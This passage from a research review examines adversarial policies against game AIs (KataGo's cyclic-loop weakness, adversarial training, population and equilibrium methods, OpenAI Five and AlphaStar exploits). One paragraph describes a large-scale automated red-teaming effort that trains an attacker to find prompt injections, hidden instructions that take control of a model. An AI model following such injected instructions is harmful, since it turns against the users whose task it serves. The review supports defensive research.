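Every adversary in the series captured loops, but the details changed from round to round. The second built a very large group inside the loop, and several later ones built small groups. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed territory and let the victim invade it, and the victim closed the loop while invading. In the ninth round, the adversary made a small diamond, which the victim surrounded with a square. A human who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but the defenders had to learn each one separately.

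A real attacker might not be able to practise on intermediate versions of a defender. The researchers trained a separate adversary against the final defender alone, starting from the same early network that had led to the gift attack. This adversary also learned to capture loops. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatens to split the victim's loop in two. The victim could save the loop by capturing some of those stones, but instead it joins up the loop and loses all of it on the next move.

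This adversary used 5% as much computation as the defender and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and another new adversary did about the same. The nine rounds therefore gave the program some protection when it searched deeply, at least against an attacker who had not followed its development.

### Why a known attack is cheap to stop

Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round the defender needed 8 and the adversary 1,195.

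The defender has the easier task. It already plays superb Go, and the adversary it faces is frozen, so it meets much the same trap in game after game. The adversary is weak in every other respect, so a defender that avoids the trap will usually win. In the first round, the defender's win rate levelled off after only 14 GPU-days.

The adversary has to find a trap that the new defender doesn't recognise, and it learns little while it is losing nearly every game. In the fourth round, the researchers moved the adversary to a defender with 64 visits, where it won about 3% of games and stopped improving. They had to go back to 4 visits and increase the number again.

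Luck also affects whether an adversary finds a defender's weakness. The adversaries in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds made little progress against defenders that searched, but the ninth adversary beat all of those defenders. The researchers think the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining a poor version of the attack.

The 18-to-1 ratio favours the defender once someone has found the attack. But a developer who wants to repair a weakness before an enemy finds it has to do the search as well as the repair. The developer also has to find every serious attack, while the enemy needs only one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers.

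They still think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program safe, because each attack is so easy to stop. The collection would have to grow much faster than it did in their experiment. One idea is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker disturbs the network's internal activity directly instead of finding moves that have the same effect. Another is to let the victim keep learning during an attack, so the attacker no longer has a fixed target. A manufacturer that freezes its policies before delivery would have to stop doing so to use this second method.

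### Changing the network

Wu's theory is that double counting comes from convolution, which passes information only between neighbouring points. A vision transformer divides the board into small squares, and every layer can pass information between any two of them. If convolution were the cause, a vision transformer should handle loops better.

Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo at the same amount of search, but they estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at about 32,000 visits a move. It won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, the professional chose a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also handled badly. KataGo's developers had fixed that weakness by adding positions by hand, and the researchers didn't have those positions.

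The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting and found it the easiest of the repaired programs to beat.

The attack on the transformer is less impressive than the others when judged by the computation it required. The adversary's total computation was more than four times the victim's, mostly because the victim had trained only briefly. The fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's training. An ordinary program trained with as much total computation as the adversary might have beaten the transformer by playing better Go. But the adversary won by capturing loops, and its earlier version had won games against the transformer without training against it.

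The transformer also lost to the adversary on a 13-by-13 board, which is evidence against the objection that its 16 layers are too few to work out what is happening across a whole board. If that were the problem, it should do better on small boards, where there is less to work out. The researchers also constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning, but the program, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%. They accept that a much deeper transformer might still solve the problem.

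### What causes the weakness?

The transformer experiment shows that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network, though convolution may make it somewhat worse. The researchers trained a small convolutional program in the same way, and it began losing to the original adversary at a lower level of skill than the transformer did. They also mention another group's program, which combined the two kinds of network and did better on a set of loop positions but still misjudged some.

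Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since an agent and its copy share blind spots. The transformer and the small convolutional program fit this account, since both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger.

The researchers describe something similar in human beginners, who often hurry to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves, but it would also protect them against the cyclic attack. As they improve, they learn to leave dead stones alone and lose that protection. Self-play may train the same habit into a program, because leaving the inner group alone is almost always right against a copy of itself that never builds loops.

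But lack of practice can't fully explain the weakness. The nine-round defender played 18% of its training games against adversaries that built loops, and still lost to new versions of them. It had apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of loop without learning a general rule for when a loop is in danger. This suggests a broader problem with how neural networks generalise from examples, which would affect other training methods too.

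These experiments cannot separate the effects of self-play from those of deep learning in general, because every program in them used both. A better test would be to attack an equally strong Go network trained without self-play. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work, also raises the possibility that Go's strategic structure is partly responsible. If self-play is the main cause, developers of combat agents might avoid the weakness by choosing a different training method, but that would not be enough if neural networks generalise poorly from any set of opponents.

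### Training against a population

One alternative to self-play is to train an agent against many opponents at once. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simple version. They trained a main agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting settings. The main agent learned to beat all of them, and each of them learned to beat the main agent. (DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used a more elaborate population, in which agents had different goals.)

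The researchers then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it. In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average, although some agents resisted much better than others. When the main agent had trained against 20 to 80 opponents, adversaries needed more steps to start winning, and larger populations generally gave more protection.

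Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. Only one player knows which is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Against agents trained with a population of opponents, adversaries did no better than an ordinary self-play opponent. Training against two opponents was enough to achieve this, and adding more made no significant difference.

Simple Push also gives better evidence on whether observing more about an opponent makes an agent more vulnerable. In the robot experiments, the humanoids observed more about their opponents than the ants did and seemed more vulnerable for that reason, but ants are also harder to topple. The researchers found no successful attack in the original form of Simple Push. They then added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 meaningless signals, and changed nothing else about how the game works. Adversaries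 now succeeded against agents trained by self-play. The players' bodies stayed the same, so a difference in stability can't explain the result.

Population training takes a lot of compute. With *n* opponents, it requires *n* + 1 times as many training steps as the main agent uses, so a population of 80 multiplies the total by 81. In Laser Tag, adversaries still succeeded, but it took them longer. These games are also tiny compared with Go, and opponents that all learn in the same way could easily share a blind spot.

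Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the opponents more carefully. The algorithm keeps a list of policies and finds the equilibrium of a game in which players may use only those policies. It then trains a best response to that equilibrium, adds it to the list, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no policy can exploit, and the process stops. PSRO avoids the endless cycle of plain self-play because it keeps the old policies on the list.

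In Go, each new best response would be an adversary like those in the nine-round experiment, where finding the adversaries took the most resources. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a promising way to discover strategies like the cyclic attack automatically, but did not test it.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, approaches an equilibrium without training a separate population. After each game, it asks how much better every other action would have done. The difference is the regret for that action. If *R*(*a*) is the total regret for action *a* so far, counting negative totals as zero, the next game uses *a* with probability

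*R*(*a*) / (the sum of *R* over all actions).

Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next game, the player chooses paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. The choices keep shifting, but when both players use this method, their average policies approach an equilibrium.

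In a longer game, CFR keeps a separate total for each situation where the player must choose. It weights the regrets by how likely chance and the opponent's choices are to lead there, assuming the player tries to reach that situation. The regret is called "counterfactual" because of this assumption. Programs based on CFR have beaten professional poker players.

The basic method has to work through the whole tree of possible games, and the tree for Go is far too large for that. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments with Dudo, a bluffing dice game, in which each extra die multiplied the time for one round of calculation by almost a hundred. With seven dice, a single round took about four and a half days for just one pair of simulated rolls.

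DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, uses a neural network and changes the reward to stop self-play from going round in circles. If the agent's policy gives action *a* the probability *π*(*a*), and a fixed reference policy gives it *ρ*(*a*), then the agent's reward *r* becomes

*r* − *η* × log(*π*(*a*) / *ρ*(*a*)),

with a matching term for the opponent's action that keeps the game zero-sum. The constant *η* sets how strongly the formula discourages the agent from using an action more often than the reference policy does. With this adjustment, training settles on a policy. That policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In idealised two-player zero-sum games, the successive policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The method has worked in Stratego, whose tree of possible games is 10^175 times larger than Go's.

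Dewey and colleagues used the DeepNash algorithm to train an agent for Liar's Poker and then measured how much trained opponents could exploit it. Each player holds hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, and the others may raise or challenge the bid. The researchers used a reduced version in which each player holds three digits from 1 to 3.

They froze copies of the agent from different points in its training and trained new agents to exploit each one. In the three-player game, a player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round. The exploiters earned about 1.0 against a copy that had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against the later copies. An exploiter with a network four times as wide did no better, so the drop was probably not just the result of the exploiters' networks being too small.

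This is evidence that self-play can make an agent less exploitable when the algorithm aims at an equilibrium. The three-player result is purely empirical, however, because the DeepNash algorithm guarantees an equilibrium only with two players. With three players, even a true equilibrium would not protect a player against every combination of opponents.

The Liar's Poker agent remained exploitable in the two-player game, where the theory is strongest. It won 44% of 1,000 hands against a trained exploiter and lost about 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. These figures are minimum estimates of the weakness. They aren't directly comparable with the cyclic adversary's 97% win rate in Go, because chance plays a large part in Liar's Poker and none in Go.

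### Spending more on the attacker

OpenAI has applied the idea of repeated attack and defence to language models on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to take control of it. The attacker earns a reward when the hidden instructions work, and the defending models earn one for resisting them and finishing their original task. The attacker trains against a varied population of defenders so that it learns to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

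OpenAI reports that this training used about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. It also says the attacker broke every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and found more successful attacks than human testers did on one set of tasks. The company used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model so far against prompt injection. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

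Language models are very different from game agents, but the project bears on how much computing it takes to find attacks in Go. Tseng and colleagues had to fine-tune their adversary again for each new defender. OpenAI's researchers say that their attacker also works against models it did not train with. If that holds up, a developer could use one attacker against many defenders and need less computing for each. An enemy with a similar attacker would also need less.

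Even a policy that no opponent could exploit would be safe only in the game it was trained for. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker who removes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. An adversarial policy, by contrast, leaves the victim's options alone. Removing actions is similar to disabling one of a robot's motors, except that the attacker chooses which action to remove in each situation.

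In the largest of the simplified poker games, the victim lost 0.09 units a hand when it could use all its actions, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which actions to remove. The attacker could see the victim's private card. In a smaller game, Kujur hid that card from the attacker, and the victim still lost 1.71 units a hand, compared with 0.98 when actions were removed at random.

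These losses show that equilibrium training doesn't account for changes to the game itself. CFR assumes a fixed game, so its guarantee no longer applies once someone removes actions. Training against a larger population of opponents doesn't restore those actions, and in Kujur's experiments, victims that continued training without them did not recover. The losses don't measure exploitability, however, because even a perfect player would do worse with fewer options.

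## What happened when OpenAI Five and AlphaStar met the public?

The Go researchers trained programs to search for KataGo's weaknesses, but the outsiders who played OpenAI's Dota 2 agents and DeepMind's StarCraft II agents had to search for weaknesses themselves. Both video games run in real time and hide much of the map from each side, which makes them more like combat than Go is. The argument about weapons depends on weaknesses that a weaker opponent can use, so it matters who beat these agents and how. A loss to a world-class team may show only that the team played better.

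### The 2017 Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one powerful character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a structure in the enemy's base. Each side also has a steady stream of creeps, weak soldiers that no player controls. They walk along fixed lanes towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet, including the towers that guard each lane.

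OpenAI started with a one-against-one version of Dota 2, which a player wins by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot that learned this version mostly through self-play. In August 2017 the bot beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0, and Sumail, the leading one-against-one player, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable.

At The International, Dota 2's annual championship, OpenAI then invited players to beat the bot by any means they liked. In more than 1,000 games, the players found three kinds of exploit. The strangest was creep pulling. The player walks past the bot's outer towers to where its creeps appear, and the new creeps chase the player instead of marching down the lane. The player returns for each new wave and eventually has dozens of creeps chasing them around the map. The player's own creeps then meet little resistance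 in the lane and gradually wear down the bot's tower, so the player never has to outfight the bot.

In the second exploit, the player used two items that make a hero faster at the start of the game. The player could get a quick first kill, but then had to turn that lead into a second kill. In the third, the player hit the bot with three to five damaging spells in quick succession before either hero had grown stronger. OpenAI says this took a lot of skill, and that several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. By its figures, 58% of players are rated below 3,000.

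Only creep pulling is clearly a weak strategy aimed at one agent. A human opponent would presumably notice the missing creeps and go after the player. The spell attack is very good play, and the speed items fall somewhere in between. OpenAI gives no win rates for any of the three, so it is unclear how reliable even creep pulling was.

All three exploits came to light after the bot lost a game to a professional called Pajkatt earlier that week. Pajkatt bought a magic wand, an item that can heal its owner, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight, then used the wand and other items to recover. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI had listed the combinations of items the bot could practise with, and the list didn't include this one. The developers added it and expected similar changes to deal with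 the other exploits. Once they knew about a weakness, it was easy to remove, as it was in Go.

Self-play had also produced a weakness. Two days after Pajkatt's win, the newest version of the bot kept losing health at the start of each game. The developers worked out that it was doing this to bait its copies into attacking too aggressively. With a match against Arteezy hours away, they used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game. More self-play later removed the habit, because the copies learned to counter it. Apparently no copy had learned to pull creeps, so the bot remained vulnerable to that tactic.

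According to Kollortz's seminar slides, *Open AI Five* (2019), the public found ways to exploit the bot about three weeks before a professional first beat it with normal play on 7 September.

### Two defeats by professionals in 2018

OpenAI Five, the bot's successor, played the five-against-five game, with a copy of the same neural network controlling each hero. In August 2018 it lost both of its games against top players at The International. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the first, against paiN Gaming, one of the 18 best teams in the world, lasted 51 minutes, and the second, against a group of Chinese stars, lasted 45. OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI attributes the first defeat to "high-level strategic pushes", meaning well-planned advances on OpenAI Five's base.

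OpenAI had also changed the rules shortly before. In earlier matches, each hero had its own indestructible courier, which kept bringing healing items so the hero could keep attacking. Six days before the announcement of the results, OpenAI began training with a single courier per team, which the enemy could kill. OpenAI did not think this change caused the defeats, although the agent had learned to attack constantly under the old rule.

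The humans may have exploited a more general weakness in long games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that early in training the agent preferred large battles to gathering resources for later. It won quickly if it got ahead, but if it fell behind, it could not recover and lost long games. The commentator Gwern similarly describes the strategies used against OpenAI Five at The International as stalling and building up for a long game.

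These defeats are poor evidence of an exploit. The winners were among the best players in the world, there were only two games, and a plan to outlast an impatient opponent would also work against people. Nothing suggests that a weaker team could have won in the same way.

### The 2019 Arena

OpenAI kept training the agent until it had used eight times as much computation. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Gwern was disappointed with the match because OG lost so quickly that nobody could tell whether the agent still played badly when it was behind.

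OpenAI (2019) then opened the agent to the public to find out whether people could exploit it or beat it reliably. The company said it had known that its one-on-one bot was exploitable, but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. The blogger Irpan (2019) expected someone to find a "cheese strategy", players' slang for a trick that wins if the opponent is unprepared.

OpenAI Five was better prepared than the 2017 bot. It played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older ones. OpenAI also randomly varied the heroes and the items they bought, so that the agent would meet a wider range of situations. The public had to play under restrictions, because the agent could play with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and did not support items that let one player control several units.

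Between 18 and 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five in OpenAI's Arena. OpenAI Five won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42. Berner and colleagues report that people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games (99.0%).

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team was responsible for ten of OpenAI Five's 42 losses. Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams, so the other 28 shared 32 wins, and at least 24 of them won exactly once. Good play or a lucky game could explain a single win, but ten wins by one team are much harder to explain that way.

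The news article *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team won its ten games, reportedly in a row. The players spread out along the lanes and attacked buildings while avoiding large battles, which were the agent's strength. They killed the agent's creeps before these could reach their base, which made the agent's attacks far less effective because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attacker has no creeps nearby. The players also used invisibility, which the agent handled badly, to escape ambushes and to strike buildings and get away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had opened a way to the Ancient, the agent was slow to defend it, and they destroyed it quickly.

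This account rests on one article, but the streak is strong evidence that the team had found a repeatable way to win. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, and the world champions had just lost twice. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says that OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so every team met the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. Players also compared notes on Reddit and Discord. The conditions were similar to those in the Go experiments, where attackers could also play repeatedly against an agent that did not learn between games, but these players had only a few days and no copy of the agent to practise on.

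The people who beat OpenAI Five were strong players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 115 people beat the agent in competitive games, with an average rating of 6,500. Of these, 63% held the game's highest rank, Immortal. The first human win came after 459 games and went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand that some people accused of cheating. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against hand-programmed bots. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the winners' ratings support his claim.

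The ten-win team's strategy was therefore targeted but probably not weak. Attacking on several fronts while refusing a decisive battle is a normal way to play Dota 2, and doing it against an opponent this good takes skill. In Go, the adversary that beat KataGo lost to novices, whom KataGo would beat. The wins against OpenAI Five show no such circle, because the people who beat it would also have beaten nearly all other human teams. Average players might have been able to learn the method with more time, but no one has shown this.

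Some of these weaknesses may have had little to do with self-play. OpenAI had written fixed rules for several decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items and how to control the courier. Brockman called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not change, but he thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility.

A few days of public play is also a small search for exploits. The Arena games, including those in which people played alongside the agent, totaled 10.7 years of playing time. OpenAI Five averaged about 250 years of practice a day during training, so it gained that much experience in roughly an hour. The 99.4% win rate shows that exploits were hard for people to find in that time, but it is much weaker evidence about what a trained attacker would have found.

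Berner and colleagues at OpenAI soon trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. This shows that an agent can beat the world champions and 99% of the public and still be far from perfect play. It is not evidence that OpenAI Five had a blind spot, because Rerun learned through self-play, without training against OpenAI Five, and was probably just better at the game.

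### AlphaStar's matches against professionals

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own forces, so they have to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is building.

The game is also non-transitive. Among Protoss units, for example, Immortals do well against Stalkers, Stalkers against Void Rays, and Void Rays against Immortals. An opponent can therefore counter an agent that settles on one army by building a different one.

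In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced ten straight wins over two professionals in matches played the previous month. AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0, although TLO, a Zerg specialist, was playing Protoss. It then beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score. DeepMind drew a different agent from a pool for each game, so a player who noticed a weakness in one game had little chance to exploit it in the next.

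MaNa won an eleventh game, a live exhibition match against a new agent. This agent had trained for seven days and had to move a camera around as people do, whereas the earlier agents could see everything visible on the map at once. It built large numbers of Stalkers, which MaNa defeated with careful scouting and a strong army of Immortals. Jeffrey reported in *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* that MaNa had found a weakness. That may be right, but MaNa never got the chance to repeat the win, and one game is not enough to tell an exploit from a good performance by one of the world's best players.

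The defeat shows the limits of internal testing. On DeepMind's own leaderboard, agents with the camera had reached ratings above 7,000, almost as high as agents without it and well above DeepMind's estimates for both professionals.

### How league training works

DeepMind knew that professionals had easily beaten earlier StarCraft programs by provoking mistakes. To make AlphaStar harder to exploit, DeepMind developed league training, in which the main agents play against a large and varied population that includes agents trained only to beat them. DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares these exploiters to a friend who helps a player improve by exposing their flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

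Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the full method in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The network first learned to imitate good human players by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. The researchers needed the human games because trial and error seldom discovers a new strategy in StarCraft. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, so it stops building them before it learns to use them.

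The researchers then made twelve copies of the imitating agents and trained them by reinforcement learning for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each race, three were main exploiters, and six were league exploiters. At intervals, the system saved a frozen copy of each agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. By the end, the league had almost 900 members.

A main agent plays about a third of its games as ordinary self-play. In half of its games it faces frozen members of the league, and it meets the hardest ones most often. If the agent wins a share *w*(*B*) of its games against opponent *B*, it will face *B* next with probability

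(1 − *w*(*B*))^*p* / (the sum of (1 − *w*(*C*))^*p* over all opponents *C*),

where *p* controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose there are three opponents, the agent beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, and *p* is 2. The agent then plays about 1% of these games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. If it chose opponents evenly, it could do well on average while losing every game to one rare strategy. With this rule, the rare strategy takes up much of its practice until it learns a defence. The remaining 15% of games go to past main exploiters and to older main agents that it can no longer beat.

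A main exploiter trains only against the main agents. It starts as a copy of the imitating agent, so at first it may lose nearly every game and learn little. When its win rate is below 20%, it plays some of its games against earlier versions of the main agents, favouring those close to its level. Once it beats all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reaches a time limit, the system freezes a copy and adds it to the league. The exploiter then restarts as a copy of the imitating agent and looks for another weakness, while the main agents keep playing the frozen copy until they can beat it.

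League exploiters look for strategies that beat every member of the league. They train against all the frozen players. The system saves copies of them under similar conditions, but resets them to their starting point only a quarter of the time. Neither kind of exploiter has to play well in general. An exploiter may win with a risky trick that any prepared opponent could stop, much like an adversarial policy.

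Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of adding exploiters to the league in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The main agents' Elo rating against a set of test opponents was 1,540 when they trained without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents improved against 17 separately trained strategies that they had not practised against. The researchers also counted non-transitive cycles of three agents, in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

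These results suggest that the league removed many weaknesses, but mostly ones that its own exploiters could find. Every exploiter began by imitating people, and the training penalised agents for moving too far from human play. A StarCraft attacker that started from random play, as the Go adversaries did, might find weaknesses that the league missed. An attacker with a frozen victim can also train for as long as it needs, whereas the league's exploiters faced main agents that were still learning.

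### Anonymous games on Battle.net

DeepMind next entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with a camera view and limits on how fast it could act. Players could choose whether to opt in to facing it, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so they did not know when they were playing it. The final version played 30 games with each race. The table shows its ratings from Vinyals and colleagues and its wins in the recordings DeepMind released.

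| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the top league, and above those of 99.8% of ranked players. But the samples are small, and a record of 18 wins in 30 games is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Unlike KataGo, AlphaStar was not superhuman even in the ordinary sense of playing better than the best humans. Its 29 defeats need no special explanation, since it often played professionals.

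Players spotted an earlier version of AlphaStar despite its disguise, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. They noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and the recordings showed actions that a human would find extremely difficult or impossible. DeepMind stopped that round of testing and began switching accounts regularly.

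Secrecy made the ratings fairer, because people played AlphaStar as they would play anyone else. It also kept them from studying one agent and returning with a plan, as the Arena teams had done. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Opponents can hardly aim a strategy at an agent they cannot identify, so AlphaStar's defeats in these games cannot be attributed to targeted play.

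Players who reviewed the recordings pointed out faults. On a StarCraft forum, one thought that AlphaStar was poor at walling off its base, countering air armies and moving into the late stages of a game, and that people who knew they were facing it could exploit these weaknesses. MaNa said that as a professional he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. These informed opinions are consistent with what happened to the 2017 Dota 2 bot, but none is backed by a series of games in which someone repeatedly beat the final AlphaStar by exploiting such a fault.

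## Does speed protect an agent from being exploited?

The fifth premise of the argument about weapons is that speed does not make up for a weakness. An agent can be fast by carrying out more actions than its opponent in the same time, or by deliberating less before each action. The Go experiments show how much protection an agent would lose if it saved time by looking ahead less.

### What less search costs

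Researchers ran several of the Go attacks against the same victim at different amounts of search. Each row of the table gives the adversary's win rate at two of these settings. The results for KataGo from 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*.

| Victim | Attack | Less search | More search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 100% with no search | 97.3% at 4,096 visits |
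| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 82% at 1 million visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Specialised loop | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine-round defender | Ninth-round adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
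| Nine-round defender | Adversary trained only against the final defender | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

The adversary's win rate falls in every row. Some samples are small, with 40 games at 100,000 visits and 50 each at one million and ten million. The difference between 82% and 72% could easily be chance, but the fall from 97.3% to 72% could not.

More search helps KataGo by letting it look further ahead, but it still relies on the network to evaluate the position at the end of each line. If the network misjudges loops, the search has to reach the capture itself, which the adversary may spend a hundred moves preparing. This would explain why search helps so slowly against the original attack. Other mistakes take very little search to correct. The passing attack, for example, depended on a single bad move, and one version that still won 88% of games when KataGo had 8 visits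 failed at 32.

According to Wang and colleagues, ten million visits take over an hour a move even on high-end consumer hardware, and the developers of ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals. If the time grows in proportion to the visits, the same hardware would need at least six minutes for one million visits, 24 seconds for 65,536 and a second and a half for 4,096. By these rough estimates, the search time needed for protection varies greatly between attacks. Against the attack in the last row, a little over a second of extra search per move cut the defender's losses from 81% to 4%. Against the specialised loop, KataGo still lost 27% of games with more than 20 extra seconds per move. Against the original attack, it lost nearly three games in four after searching for an hour a move.

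Search also improves play against ordinary opponents, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether it helps as much against an attack. They gave each program more search and compared how quickly its win rate rose against each adversary with how quickly it rose against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. The repaired programs improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against their copies. They did fairly well by this measure against the gift attack and the attack in the last row.

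The attacker doesn't need to search for long. The original cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits a move, and more did not help and may have hurt. It used 600 visits a move when it beat KataGo playing with ten million. Most of the adversary's computation had gone into training, so it could play quickly, while KataGo's only protection during the game was to search more, which is slow.

Training an adversary takes more computation when the victim searches more. The adversary in the last row learned to win over 60% of games against the defender at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days. Moving to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computation, largely because every practice game took longer. Cutting an agent's search therefore reduces the computation needed to train an adversary against it, and also makes the agent easier to beat.

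These results apply to agents that search, but many agents for fast environments, such as AlphaStar, choose actions directly from a network. Search needs a model that predicts what each action will lead to. The rules of Go supply a perfect one, but Vinyals and colleagues avoided search in StarCraft because the available models were imperfect. An agent without search has no search time to cut, so acting sooner does not make its decisions worse. The Go results don't show whether such an agent would be more or less exploitable than one that searches. KataGo with its search switched off is a poor substitute for such an agent, because its developers trained it to play with search.

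### Did AlphaStar win through speed?

AlphaStar is a good test of action speed because its developers limited how fast it could act and later tightened the limits. In the matches of December 2018, it took 350 milliseconds on average to respond. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for its opponent MaNa and 678 for its opponent TLO, although rapid-fire keys inflated TLO's figure. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or reactions. Five days after announcing the results, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

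The dispute is mainly about those bursts. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa and of 15 other professional games. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa averaged 615 actions a minute in his fastest five seconds, and AlphaStar averaged 495 in its fastest five. But MaNa reached that rate early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precise commands that helped destroy MaNa's army.

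In combat, the professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and Korzekwa found no clear case of a human exceeding about 450. AlphaStar's peak was close to or above 500 in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics did. Korzekwa was not an expert player and had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle. The evidence that AlphaStar had superhuman control in combat is fairly strong, but nobody replayed the matches with a slower agent, so the evidence that it would have lost without that control is weaker.

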